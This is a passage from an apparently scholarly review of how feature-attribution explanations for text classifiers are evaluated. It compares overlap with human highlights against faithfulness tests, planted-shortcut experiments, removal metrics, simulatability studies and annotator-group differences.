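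The models may also have seen the data before. Brandl and Eberle think the English film reviews were probably in the training data, and they cannot rule out that the human rationales were too. They consider this less likely for the forced labour articles, where agreement was lower. Prior exposure could explain that difference, but so could the articles' greater length and the models' poor classification of some indicators. For abuse of vulnerability, accuracy ranged from 0.39 to 0.65. Llama 3.1's results in Danish are some evidence against simple memorisation, since the model does not officially support the language. However, the Danish highlights have been public since 2022, so the model could have seen them. New texts, highlighted after the models' training had ended, would be a better test.

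Another reason for the high agreement is that the models and annotators had almost the same task. Both received a text and a label and had to pick out the evidence for that label. A model can do this well by using what it learned about how people justify sentiment, regardless of what led to its own classification. Brandl and Eberle say they do not know why self-explanations agree so much better with people, but they mention training on human feedback as one possible cause.

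To test faithfulness, the researchers masked the words chosen by people, by the model in its self-explanations and by relevance propagation, and measured how much the probability of the model's answer changed. The three selections had similar effects overall, though their order varied by task and model. Relevance propagation may look weaker in this test than it is, because many of the tokens it ranked highest were in the instruction rather than the text. Still, a gap of about 0.5 in kappa on film reviews did not come with a consistent gap in faithfulness.

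### What carries over to other data and models

Text length has a similar effect in several of these studies. BERT's Shapley values covered 30% of the distance from chance to a perfect score on e-SNLI but only 10% on the much longer Movie Reviews. In the study by Jeyaraj and Delany, SHAP's IoU was 0.65 on hate speech and below 0.10 on film reviews, even though the review classifier was more accurate. Long reviews contain many passages that support the label, and annotators often choose different ones. At least two of the three workers highlighted the same word in only 92 of 850 positive reviews. An attribution method is unlikely to match such highlights, even if it describes the classifier well.

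The ranking of methods is much less stable. In ERASER, LIME scored highest on e-SNLI and FEVER. In the study by Qureshi and colleagues, it scored lowest on HateXplain but highest on BullySent when they selected a fixed number of tokens. SHAP's position against gradient methods is somewhat more consistent. It scored lower for every classifier that Talukdar and colleagues tested, and lower than gradient times input in most of the comparisons by Atanasova and colleagues. But it scored well above Integrated Gradients on the hate speech posts used by Jeyaraj and Delany, who did not count function words and tuned a separate cut-off for each method. A researcher choosing a method for new data should therefore not rely on a published ranking, particularly one from a different kind of text.

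The methods that best match human rationales are often not the most faithful. Attention is the clearest example. On three of the ERASER datasets, it had high overlap with human rationales but low comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness. Atanasova and colleagues also found that methods with high scores on one property did not necessarily have high scores on the other.

Most of this evidence comes from BERT and models of similar size. The version of BERT that Atanasova and colleagues used has 110 million parameters. Recent work has not used much larger models. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports precision against e-SNLI highlights for a model with 0.8 billion parameters, and only for its correct predictions. The largest models in these comparisons are the four that Brandl and Eberle tested. They are small by current standards, and their internals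 are accessible, as relevance propagation requires.

How people use a model may matter as much as its size. BERT classifiers are trained on the task and take little input besides the text, whereas large language models usually work from a prompt. For the prompted models, relevance propagation agreed with human highlights at about chance level, so the margins researchers have measured on BERT may not hold for a large model that classifies from instructions.

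## What an overlap score can and cannot show about an attribution method

Relevance propagation agreed with human rationales at about chance level on the language models that Brandl and Eberle tested. That score depends on the method, the models and the human reference, so it cannot show whether the method or the models were responsible. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, makes a similar point about any explanation that seems unreasonable. Yet the idea that human highlights are the right answer persists. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), another survey, suggests that the highlights in HateXplain "could serve as the ground-truth explanations".

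### Four cases

Suppose two classifiers both label "The plot is thin but the acting is wonderful" as positive. One relies on "acting" and "wonderful", the two words in the majority mask. The other has learned that reviews containing "but" tend to be positive, and it ignores every other word. An attribution method can describe either classifier accurately or inaccurately.

| The classifier relies on | The attribution is | Words it shows | Token F1 |
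|---|---|---|---|
| acting, wonderful | true | acting, wonderful | 1.00 |
| acting, wonderful | false | plot, thin | 0 |
| but | true | but | 0 |
| but | false | acting, wonderful | 1.00 |

Suppose a sentiment classifier relies on a shortcut that annotators did not highlight. An attribution method that correctly identifies the shortcut gets an overlap score of zero, while one that highlights the annotators' sentiment words instead gets a perfect score. A developer who chose between them by overlap would pick the method that fails to reveal the shortcut.

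A false attribution can score as well as a true one, even when the classifier is sound. Suppose annotators highlighted "wonderful" and "acting", but the classifier relied on "wonderful" alone. A true attribution would select only "wonderful" and have an F1 of 0.67. A false attribution that selected only "acting" would have the same F1.

Overlap can still be informative under some conditions, which a simple model makes clearer. Let $h$ be the probability that the classifier relies on the highlighted words in a given text, and $t$ the probability that the method describes the classifier truly. When the method is wrong, let $g$ be the probability that it shows the highlighted words anyway. If each text counts as a full match or none, and these events are independent, the expected score is

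$$t h + (1-t)\,g = g + t\,(h-g)$$

The score rises with $t$ only if $h$ is greater than $g$. Suppose the classifier uses the highlighted words in 80% of texts, so $h$ is 0.80, and a faulty attribution shows more or less random words, so $g$ is about 0.2. More faithful methods then score higher, and ranking methods by overlap works. But suppose a method favours sentiment words whatever the classifier does, so $g$ is 0.95. That method would score 0.95 even if it never described the classifier correctly, while a perfectly faithful method would score 0.80.

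Researchers rarely know $h$ or $g$. They often run the comparison to find out $h$, and $g$ depends on how a method goes wrong, which is hard to establish without knowing what the classifier used.

### The case against using agreement with people

Jacovi and Goldberg argued that tests of faithfulness should not use human labels or human judgement, because an attribution method has to explain wrong predictions as well as right ones, whereas human labels reflect what people expect the model to do. If a classifier classified the example review as negative, a faithful attribution might point to "thin", but the human highlights would still be "acting" and "wonderful".

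Jacovi and Goldberg were most worried about explanations that are convincing but false. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they argued that people who ask for an explanation want to understand the decision, which is a different goal from persuading them that it is correct. They concluded that pursuing plausibility is an ethical issue.

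*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes the simpler objection that what people know about a task is independent of the model. In the table of four cases, the classifier changes halfway down but the human mask stays the same. Because the mask would be the same for any classifier, it can't by itself show whether an explanation describes a particular one.

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin et al., 2023) recommends that researchers in explainable AI (XAI) stop using plausibility to evaluate or optimise explanation methods. Plausibility was the most common criterion in the papers covered by *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), where 68 of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation used it. The review also warns against confusing plausibility with correctness.

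Jin and colleagues argue that an attribution method should be judged against the classifier's decision process, because its job is to show how the classifier decided. Human knowledge is a sensible standard for the classifier itself, whose job is to get the label right. They compare explanation methods to microscopes and MRI scanners, which people use to see what they otherwise could not, so matching people's expectations is not a reason to choose one.

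They also argue that plausibility and faithfulness are independent once the explanation is given, so one cannot indicate the other. This argument is weaker because it relies on a causal diagram with no connection between the model and the human explanations. In practice, a classifier learns from labels that people often chose for the same reasons they highlight. That connection is why $h$ can be high and why overlap can carry some information about faithfulness.

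In their strongest argument, Jin and colleagues assume that the attributions are faithful and consider what happens when people use them to make decisions. Plausible explanations make people more likely to accept a prediction, including a wrong one. Jin and colleagues proved that if plausibility is unrelated to whether the prediction is correct, a person working with the model cannot be more accurate than both the model alone and the person alone.

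For example, suppose a classifier is right on 90% of texts and a person on 80%. If the person accepts 70% of the predictions regardless of whether they are correct, and decides the other 30% alone, their joint accuracy is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 87%. Suppose instead that the explanations look less plausible when the classifier is wrong, so the person accepts 95% of the correct predictions and only 30% of the wrong ones. The accepted correct predictions make up 85.5% of all texts. The person decides another 11.5% alone and gets 80% of those right, so their joint accuracy is 85.5% + 0.8 × 11.5% = 94.7%.

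For this use, overlap would therefore be more informative if reported separately for correct and incorrect predictions. The target should be a large difference between the two, not a high average. Brandl and Eberle compared explanations only for correct answers, and Jeyaraj and Delany only for texts that their classifier had correctly flagged, so neither study can show whether such a difference exists.

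### What overlap could measure instead

Some researchers keep plausibility as a criterion because it may help readers. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, includes it among the properties an explanation should have, on the grounds that explanations that match people's expectations are easier to accept and interpret. This is a reasonable claim about readability, but easier acceptance is harmful when the prediction is wrong. Jin and colleagues cite an experiment in which misleading explanations increased 47 law students' trust in an unfair model for bail decisions.

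*Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) treats faithfulness as a prerequisite, because doctors need an accurate picture of how the model works. They can then judge how plausible each explanation is and use implausible ones to catch the model's errors, which they couldn't do if the method made every explanation look plausible.

Others use overlap to judge the classifier. In *BAGEL*, Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022) built a benchmark for explanations of graph neural networks, which process items and the links between them. They turned the Movie Reviews texts into graphs and scored explanations against the human highlights by token F1 and AUPRC. They use this score to judge whether the model is right for the right reasons, and separate tests to judge the explanation method. They also objected to calling the overlap score "accuracy", since matching a human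 rationale does not guarantee that an explanation contains the model's own reasoning.

This division of labour answers much of the criticism, provided that a separate test has shown the attributions to be faithful. Low overlap then can't be due to the method, and suggests that the classifier relied on unexpected evidence or that the human highlights are incomplete. But faithfulness is a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg expected every explanation method to fail on some inputs, because an explanation simplifies the model, and they proposed measuring how faithful a method is for a particular task or kind of input.

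Even if an attribution method rarely fails, a low score on a single text is hard to interpret. Suppose a method describes the classifier correctly on 90% of texts, and the classifier uses a shortcut on 5%. If every incorrect description misses the highlighted words, overlap will be low on 14.5% of texts: the 10% that the method gets wrong and the 4.5% where it correctly reports a shortcut. Only about a third of the low-scoring texts would involve a shortcut.

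Low overlap is still useful for finding texts to inspect. If the same unexpected word keeps appearing in them, as "Posting" did in the religion classifier, a developer can delete or replace it and see whether the predictions change. The highlights help find the word, but the evidence that the classifier depends on it comes from this experiment.

Overlap with human highlights does not measure faithfulness, even when a separate faithfulness test is also run. If two methods are equally faithful, a developer who wants readable explanations might reasonably prefer the one that matches the highlights better. However, that method could still give plausible explanations for wrong predictions.

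### Planting the evidence

Testing whether an attribution is true requires knowing what the classifier used. One way to know is to plant the evidence in the training data. In its catalogue of evaluation methods, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) says that comparing an attribution with a reference that follows from how the data was made tests faithfulness, while comparing it with human judgement tests plausibility.

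Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, changed both the texts and the labels of 12,000 beer reviews:

1. They gave each review a new label, positive or negative, at random, so that the original words no longer predicted it.
2. In the positive reviews, they changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the". In the negative ones, they changed them all to "a".
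3. They trained classifiers on 10,000 of the reviews and checked their accuracy on new ones.
4. They measured how much of the attribution went to the articles.

A classifier that ignored the articles would be right about half the time. The classifiers were right on more than 97% of 1,000 test reviews, which is practically impossible by luck, so they must have used the articles. An attribution method should therefore give the articles nearly all the weight.

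In an LSTM classifier, articles such as "the" made up 7.9% of the words but received 8.6% of the attention weight. Over 11 training runs, their average share of the weight was 10.3%. One defence of attention is that an LSTM mixes information from neighbouring words, so the weight on a word next to "the" may partly reflect "the". But a reader who sees the neighbour highlighted would still draw the wrong conclusion.

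In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, and those in the other half were set at random to all "a" or all "the". When the articles in the second half matched the label, they received 12.0% of the attention on average, about as much as the uninformative articles in the first half.

Zhou and colleagues also tested models that select a few words and classify the text using only those, including the design by Lei and colleagues. When every article was informative, these models selected nearly all the articles and little else, except for one model that tended to pick the first few words of the review. In the harder version, they again selected almost only articles, but Lei's design often included uninformative ones. Its classifier received those words but evidently did not use them, since accuracy stayed above 97%.

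Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted evidence without removing the ordinary kind. They added synthetic examples to three existing datasets, making each about 20% larger. Each synthetic example was a real text with special tokens inserted at random positions and a label that depended only on those tokens. They used three types of shortcut:

- **Single token:** the token "#0" means label 0, and "#1" means label 1.
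- **Token in context:** "#0" or "#1" determines the label only if another special token also appears.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens appear, and their order determines the label.

They then checked that the classifiers had learned the shortcuts. On new texts containing the shortcuts, the BERT classifiers were right at least 99.7% of the time, compared with 50% for classifiers trained on the original data. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 points.

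The table shows precision for BERT on SST-2, whose sentences average 20 tokens, and on IMDB, whose film reviews are about ten times as long. Precision is the share of top-ranked tokens that belong to the shortcut, using the top token for the single-token shortcut and the top two for the others.

| Method | SST-2, single | SST-2, context | SST-2, order | IMDB, single | IMDB, context | IMDB, order |
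|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Gradient times input, summed | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The settings mattered as much as the choice of method. Taking the L2 norm of the gradient found nearly every planted token, but averaging the same gradient found fewer than half. The precision of Integrated Gradients on the SST-2 single-token shortcut fell from 0.71 to 0.29 when the baseline used embeddings of zeros instead of mask tokens. LIME needed many altered copies of each text. On a set of Wikipedia comments, its precision for the single-token shortcut rose from 0.67 with 100 copies to 1.00 with 3,000.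 This supports the suspicion that the 128 copies Qureshi and colleagues used were too few.

The ranking of methods also changed with the classifier. On an LSTM, summed gradient times input found the single-token shortcut every time, while the L2 norm of the gradient had a precision of only about 0.50 on most of the two-token shortcuts. It may usually have found one of the two tokens and missed the other. These results come from one trained copy of each classifier, so small differences are weak evidence.

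For BERT, the planted-token test and the human highlights agree on which of two gradient methods is better. Atanasova and colleagues found that averaged gradient times input matched the e-SNLI highlights barely better than chance, while the L2 norm of the plain gradient did much better. The L2 norm also wins by a wide margin on the planted tokens. The model of $h$ and $g$ predicts this agreement when a classifier mostly uses sensible evidence and a poor method makes noisy errors. Overlap ranked the two methods correctly here, but the planted evidence was needed to confirm it.

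### How far planted evidence goes

A method that cannot find a decisive planted token is a poor choice for finding natural shortcuts of the same kind in a similar classifier. Finding the token is weaker evidence in the method's favor, because a token such as "#0" determines the label by itself and has no other meaning, while the evidence in an ordinary review is spread over many words, some of which repeat or modify each other.

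When a single token decides the label, any sensible definition of importance ranks that token first. Sensible definitions don't always agree on natural phrases. For example, exact Shapley values and occlusion disagree even on whether "good" in "not good" supports the negative label. Both calculations are correct, so planting more evidence in the test data would not settle which one a reader needs.

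The test also requires a specially trained classifier, and a method that works on that classifier may do worse on the one developers actually use. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend a "dry run", in which developers first try their method on models that are guaranteed to use known features. This makes most sense when the planted features resemble the shortcuts the developers are worried about. Bastings and colleagues chose their two-token shortcuts with natural ones in mind, such as film ratings like "3 out of 10", where no single word reveals the label.

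A model may not use the planted evidence even when it could. Zhou and colleagues examined an earlier image dataset in which the background perfectly predicted whether the animal was a dog or a bird. They found that a model could also reach high accuracy from the animal alone, so an attribution that ignored the background might have been correct. Randomising the labels prevents a model from reaching high accuracy without the planted evidence. For graphs, Rathee and colleagues instead add misleading links and test explanations only where the retrained model's prediction has changed to match them.

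Neither of the text experiments included SHAP. Zhou and colleagues tested it on photographs of birds with planted changes such as watermarks and blurring, and it performed best of five methods. When the altered regions covered 40% of the image, SHAP gave them 69% of the attribution on average, although the classifiers relied almost entirely on those regions. It also found some kinds of change much better than others. These image results are a poor guide to how well SHAP would find planted words, because that depends partly on the text explainer and what replaces the hidden tokens.

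### Limits of removing words

Researchers can measure comprehensiveness and sufficiency on any classifier, without planted evidence or retraining. The main drawback is that removing words leaves unnatural text.

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, showed that unfamiliar text can distort sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores. They trained BERT classifiers on one kind of review, then explained the classifiers' predictions on that kind and on others. They expected the attributions to look less faithful on unfamiliar reviews, but in many cases both scores improved.

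The table gives sufficiency scores for a classifier trained on Yelp reviews and tested on Yelp and on SST, whose sentences come from film reviews. The scale is reversed, so higher scores are better.

| Method | Yelp | SST | Lead over random, Yelp | Lead over random, SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.23 | 0.41 | – | – |
| Attention | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Attention scaled by its gradient | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
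| DeepLIFT | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Gradient times input | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Every method's score rises on SST, but its lead over a random baseline shrinks. Integrated Gradients appears to improve from 0.25 to 0.41, yet on SST the words it selects are no more sufficient than random ones. Chrysostomou and Aletras call the increases misleading and recommend trusting a method on unfamiliar text only if it beats a random baseline. Comparing against random words also helps on familiar text, because deleting random words produces strange sentences too. This only partly solves the problem, since some deletions damage a sentence more than others.

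Like occlusion, removal tests can also fail when evidence is redundant. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that needs only one of two features. If a test removed features one by one, removing the first would have no effect because the second would still be there. A method that correctly ranked the first feature at the top would get no credit until both were removed.

Some researchers remove the highest-scoring features and then retrain the model, so that it is familiar with the shortened texts. But the new model may learn to use other features that work just as well. Its accuracy then stays the same, and the test wrongly rejects an accurate explanation of the original model.

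### When the highlighted words are the answer

In some tasks, the marked words are what the system is supposed to find. For example, if translators mark the mistranslated words in a text and a program has to find them, the translators' marks are a reference for the program's output, just as class labels are for a classifier. The program can find the errors by any means, and its overlap with the marks measures how well it does the task. Huang and Lane compared programs for a task of this kind, marking unsupported words in generated text.

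An attribution method can be part of such a system. If a model gives each translation a single quality score, a developer could run SHAP on the score and show users the words that lowered it most. Overlap with the translators' marks would fairly measure how well the model and SHAP together locate errors, but it would not show whether SHAP describes the model accurately. The model might have learned that very short translations tend to be bad, and SHAP might show that no particular word mattered. The system would then fail to locate the errors even though the explanation was correct.

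WikiAttack's highlights of personal attacks are a good reference for evaluating a tool that shows moderators where the attack is, but a poor one for judging whether an attribution method reveals why a classifier flagged the comment.

### Predicting what the model will do

Another way to judge an explanation is by whether it helps someone predict the model's behaviour, a property called simulatability. Someone who had seen "but" highlighted in the example review would predict that the classifier would label "The plot is thin but the acting is dull" positive, while someone who had seen "acting" and "wonderful" highlighted would probably predict negative. The first prediction is right, because the invented classifier relies on "but". The explanation that correctly reports the shortcut therefore does better on this test, although its overlap score was zero.

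The person has to predict the model's output, whether or not it is correct. This avoids a problem that Jacovi and Goldberg identified in tests of how well people perform a task with explanations. In those tests, an explanation can help just by looking more plausible when the model is right.

The choice of text people predict on also matters. In *Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI* (2024), participants saw a sentence and an explanation of the model's prediction for it, then guessed that prediction. People can often guess the label from the sentence alone, and highlighted insults may give away the answer without showing how the model reached it. Asking participants about a different text makes both problems less likely, particularly if researchers also measure how well people predict without an explanation.

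Fluent explanations often fail this kind of test. According to *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025), explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often misled people about how the models would behave.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used the test to compare attributions with explanations that language models write themselves. They studied three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which answered questions about Wikipedia passages. For each of 1,204 pairs of questions about the same passage, the test ran as follows:

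1. The model answered both questions.
2. A second language model, GPT-5-mini, saw the first question and answer and predicted the model's answer to the second question.
3. GPT-5-mini predicted again, this time with an explanation of the first answer.
4. The researchers measured how much the explanation increased the share of exactly correct predictions.

The attributions came from a version of SHAP that scores sentences and words. The researchers put the highest-scoring sentences and words into a template, such as "The most important token for the model's prediction is 'Arthur'". They also collected short justifications the models wrote after answering and step-by-step reasoning the models wrote before answering.

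| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Top sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Justification after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Reasoning before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

The figures are changes in percentage points. Single words hardly helped, but we can infer little from this about word attributions for classifiers. In both examples that Hong and Roth print in full, the top word was part of the answer that GPT-5-mini had already seen ("Arthur" in "Arthur Woolf" and "pseudo" in "pseudo-sciences"). In sentiment classification, the answer is a label, so a word from the review would be new information about what the model used.

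The gain from whole sentences is also hard to interpret. The prompts printed in the paper contain the questions and the first answer but not the passage, so a sentence from the passage may have helped by supplying facts. Randomly chosen sentences raised Llama 3's score by 4.5 points, while the top-scoring sentence raised it by 16.9, which suggests that the attribution did add something. But when DeepSeek-R1 made the predictions, the gain from the top-scoring sentence was only 3.9 points.

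Step-by-step reasoning helped both predictors most, but much of its information was not specific to the model that wrote it. When GPT-5-mini used Llama 3's reasoning to predict the other two models' answers, the gain was still 18.2 points on average, about three quarters of the gain for Llama 3 itself. An explanation can therefore improve predictions by giving information about the task, and testing it on other models helps show how much of the improvement comes from that information.

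## Whether human highlights are complete, and whose they are

Comparing attributions with human highlights helps judge a classifier only if the highlights contain the good reasons for a label. People who explain something rarely give every reason. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research, describes a theory in which people work out the causes of an event and then select a few to mention. An annotator who does this with a film review will leave out words that support the label just as well.

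### Testing highlights on classifiers

Carton and colleagues tested human highlights the way other researchers test attributions, by removing words and checking how the classifier's output changed. They trained logistic regression, random forest, LSTM and RoBERTa classifiers on each of six datasets: WikiAttack, SST, Movie Reviews, MultiRC, FEVER and e-SNLI.

They reversed the sign of sufficiency, so that a high value is good. In the notation used earlier, with $r$ as the highlighted words, it becomes

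$$\text{Suff}(r) = 1 - \max(0,\; m(x)_j - m(r)_j)$$

Comprehensiveness, $\text{Comp}(r)$, has its usual sign. For both measures, a rise in the classifier's probability counts as no change, so the scores stay between 0 and 1.

In five of the six datasets, human highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate classifier, than for logistic regression or random forests. A gold standard should have done best on RoBERTa. Comprehensiveness was better for RoBERTa than for the simple classifiers, but still only 0.3 to 0.5. Movie Reviews had the second-highest comprehensiveness, although its annotators were not told to mark all the evidence.

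### Correcting for the output on an empty text

RoBERTa's low sufficiency is partly a product of the formula. If a classifier is never very confident, its output cannot fall far, so almost any selection of words looks sufficient. Carton and colleagues therefore compare each score with the result for an empty text, $\varnothing$. They call the total fall in output from the full text to the empty one the null difference:

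$$\text{NullDiff} = \max(0,\; m(x)_j - m(\varnothing)_j)$$

$$\text{NormSuff}(r) = \frac{\text{Suff}(r) - \text{Suff}(\varnothing)}{1 - \text{Suff}(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{NormComp}(r) = \frac{\text{Comp}(r)}{\text{NullDiff}}$$

An invented example shows how the correction can reverse a comparison:

| | Hesitant classifier | Confident classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Output, full text | 0.65 | 0.99 |
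| Output, highlighted words only | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Output, empty text | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sufficiency | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Normalised sufficiency | 0.33 | 0.61 |

The highlighted words recover only a third of the hesitant classifier's confidence, but its raw sufficiency is higher.

The correction matters most for WikiAttack comments that contain no attack. In one, "makes sense . have a good one .", the annotators rightly highlighted nothing. The classifier predicts "no attack" even for an empty text, so keeping only the highlighted words, here none, barely changes its output. Raw sufficiency is 0.971, which looks excellent, while comprehensiveness is 0. Normalised sufficiency is also 0, because the rationale is itself the empty text. The test therefore cannot assess highlights that are correctly empty.

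Normalising mostly removed the simple classifiers' advantage in sufficiency, but it works poorly when the null difference is small, because the formulas then divide by a number close to zero. For example, logistic regression on SST often gave probabilities between 0.5 and 0.7, and its normalised scores were suspiciously high. The scores also depend on when training stops. RoBERTa's accuracy settled after one pass through the training data, but its sufficiency and comprehensiveness kept changing, so small differences in either measure mean little.

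### Missing evidence, or a classifier that cannot use it

Sufficiency may be low because the annotators left out evidence that the label depends on, or because the classifier has not learned to use the evidence they marked. Carton and colleagues give an example of each.

In a FEVER example, the claim is "1997 was the year No Way Out was released". The first sentence of the passage introduces *No Way Out* as an album, and the second gives the release date but calls the album "It". The human rationale leaves out the album's title in the passage, and its sufficiency is 0.005. Carton and colleagues blame the highlights for this score, since nothing in them connects "It" to the album.

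In an e-SNLI example, a man "sits" on a couch in the premise and is "laying" down on it in the hypothesis. Annotators highlighted those two words, which contain the whole contradiction, yet sufficiency is 0.002. Carton and colleagues attribute this to the classifier not having learned that the two postures exclude each other. But comprehensiveness is 0.999, so its prediction on the full sentences did depend on these words. It may have learned the rule and failed only because a two-word text is unlike anything in its training data.

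The sufficiency scores in these examples are almost identical, so someone has to read the texts to find out what went wrong. It would be useful to show the highlighted words to people who have not seen the rest of the text. If they can work out the label, the highlights are sufficient and the classifier is at fault.

Low comprehensiveness can reveal a different omission. One WikiAttack comment contains two insults, but the annotators marked only the first. Sufficiency is a perfect 1.0, but comprehensiveness is 0.001 because the classifier can still recognise an attack from the second insult when the first is removed. The annotators had to mark every attack, so leaving the second insult unmarked was their error.

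To find out whether strange fragments were the problem, Carton and colleagues also trained and tested RoBERTa on the highlighted words alone. In four of the six datasets, this classifier was more accurate on highlighted words than one trained on full texts. In three of those four, it was also more accurate than the full-text classifier was on full texts. The highlights in those datasets must therefore contain a good deal of information about the label.

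That information may come from where the highlights fall rather than from the words themselves. The gain from retraining was clearest on e-SNLI, where annotators were allowed to highlight only the hypothesis in neutral pairs. A classifier trained on the highlights could learn to label a pair neutral whenever the premise has no words left, without understanding either sentence. On SST and WikiAttack, the highlighted words gave poor accuracy, which is consistent with their leaving out useful evidence. But SST's mask comes from a heuristic, and WikiAttack has only 1,049 comments with highlights, which is not much to train on.

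### Words that repeat or depend on each other

Carton and colleagues also removed randomly chosen words from each human rationale, in steps from 0% to 100%, and measured normalised sufficiency and comprehensiveness at each step. They treated the removed words as part of the text outside the rationale, which is why the two measures can behave differently.

Suppose an annotator highlights "wonderful" and "superb" in a positive review. Dropping "superb" from the rationale hardly changes sufficiency, because "wonderful" is still enough for the label. But it lowers comprehensiveness, because the rest of the text now contains "superb", which also supports the label. If the rationale is "not good" in a negative review, dropping "good" lowers sufficiency, because "not" alone is not enough for the label. Comprehensiveness hardly changes, because "good" alone does not make the rest of the text negative.

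| Highlighted words | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Datasets with this pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat each other | falls slowly | falls fast | Movie Reviews, SST, WikiAttack |
| Work only together | falls fast | falls slowly | e-SNLI, MultiRC |
| Are few and each informative | falls fast | falls fast | FEVER |
| Are mostly irrelevant | falls slowly | falls slowly | none |

Carton and colleagues attribute FEVER's pattern to irrelevant words in one passage, but by their own scheme it indicates a concise rationale.

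Overlap scores don't account for these relations between words. If the highlighted words repeat each other, an attribution that finds half of them may have found all the evidence needed for the label, but its recall still falls. Half of the words may explain nothing if they are evidence only in combination. For example, an attribution that selected "laying" but not "sits" would have an F1 of 0.67 against the human rationale, although "laying" alone contradicts nothing.

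### Differences between groups of annotators

Highlights also depend on who makes them. For *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard recruited annotators from six groups, defined by two age ranges (under 36 and over 37) and three ethnic categories (Black, Latino and White). Each group annotated all the texts once, 480 from DynaSent, 263 from SST-2 and 500 from CoS-E. Each person labelled and highlighted about ten texts.

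The researchers kept 744 of 929 participants, excluding people mainly because their reported ethnicity did not match their recruitment profile. Many people recruited as Latino described themselves as White, and on SST-2 only 52 of 96 Latino recruits remained. The researchers point out that these mismatches are not necessarily errors, since people often identify with more than one group. Excluding these people probably makes the groups look more distinct than they are in the population.

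Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues compared highlights only where all six annotator groups chose the same label, to keep disagreements over labels out of the comparison. This left 209 texts from DynaSent, 152 from SST-2 and 161 from CoS-E. White annotators' highlights were on average closer to those of the other groups, while younger Black annotators' were further away, especially on the sentiment datasets.

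It is hard to say how much of this is due to age or ethnicity, because each text had only one annotation per group, so agreement between two people from the same group could not be measured. If two younger Black annotators would differ from each other as much as from an older White annotator, the differences are between individuals rather than groups.

The researchers then fine-tuned 16 transformer models and compared their attributions with each group's highlights. They computed the attributions with layer-wise relevance propagation and attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers. On the sentiment datasets, relevance propagation matched older annotators' highlights better than younger annotators' in every ethnic group, except for White annotators on SST-2. They conclude that the models align best with older and White annotators. They suggest that the exception arises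 partly because SST's film reviews use informal language that is more popular with younger people.

A simpler possible explanation is that groups who highlight more words would score higher even with random attributions. For each group, the researchers selected the share of tokens that the group had highlighted on average. Chance F1 at that length equals the rationale density, which the table gives for each group.

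| Annotators | DynaSent | SST-2 | CoS-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, older | 33.7% | 32.1% | 31.9% |
| Black, younger | 32.5% | 25.1% | 32.9% |
| Latino, older | 31.5% | 30.7% | 34.1% |
| Latino, younger | 29.8% | 27.8% | 32.2% |
| White, older | 34.7% | 29.1% | 33.3% |
| White, younger | 29.1% | 32.7% | 33.6% |

On the sentiment datasets, older annotators in every ethnic group highlighted more than younger ones, except for White annotators on SST-2. The models' scores followed the same pattern. On CoS-E, where the groups' highlight densities were closest together, the models' scores showed no large differences between groups.

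The gap between the highest and lowest density, which averages 0.051 over the three datasets, is also close to the average gap in token F1 between a model's best and worst group, which was 0.054. The models' average F1 was 0.29, about what random selections of these lengths would give. The match is not conclusive, because the densities cover all the annotated texts and not just those with full agreement on the label. Subtracting the score of a random ranking from each group's F1 would show whether any real difference in alignment remains.

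Larger models predicted the labels better, but their attributions usually overlapped less with the highlights, and the gaps between annotator groups did not shrink with size. If the scores are mostly chance, neither result shows much about whose reasons the models' predictions depend on. A separate question is whether attributions match highlights equally well for posts about different groups, regardless of who annotated them.

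### What a majority vote removes

Annotators can agree on a label but have different good reasons for choosing it. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues give the example of the CoS-E question "Where would you find people standing in a line outside?", whose answer is "bus depot". One person might highlight "people standing" and another "a line outside", and neither would be wrong. A majority vote treats the less popular choice as a mistake. Muscato and colleagues object in *Disagreeing Rationales* that majority voting discards reasonable disagreement, particularly in subjective tasks such as hate speech detection.

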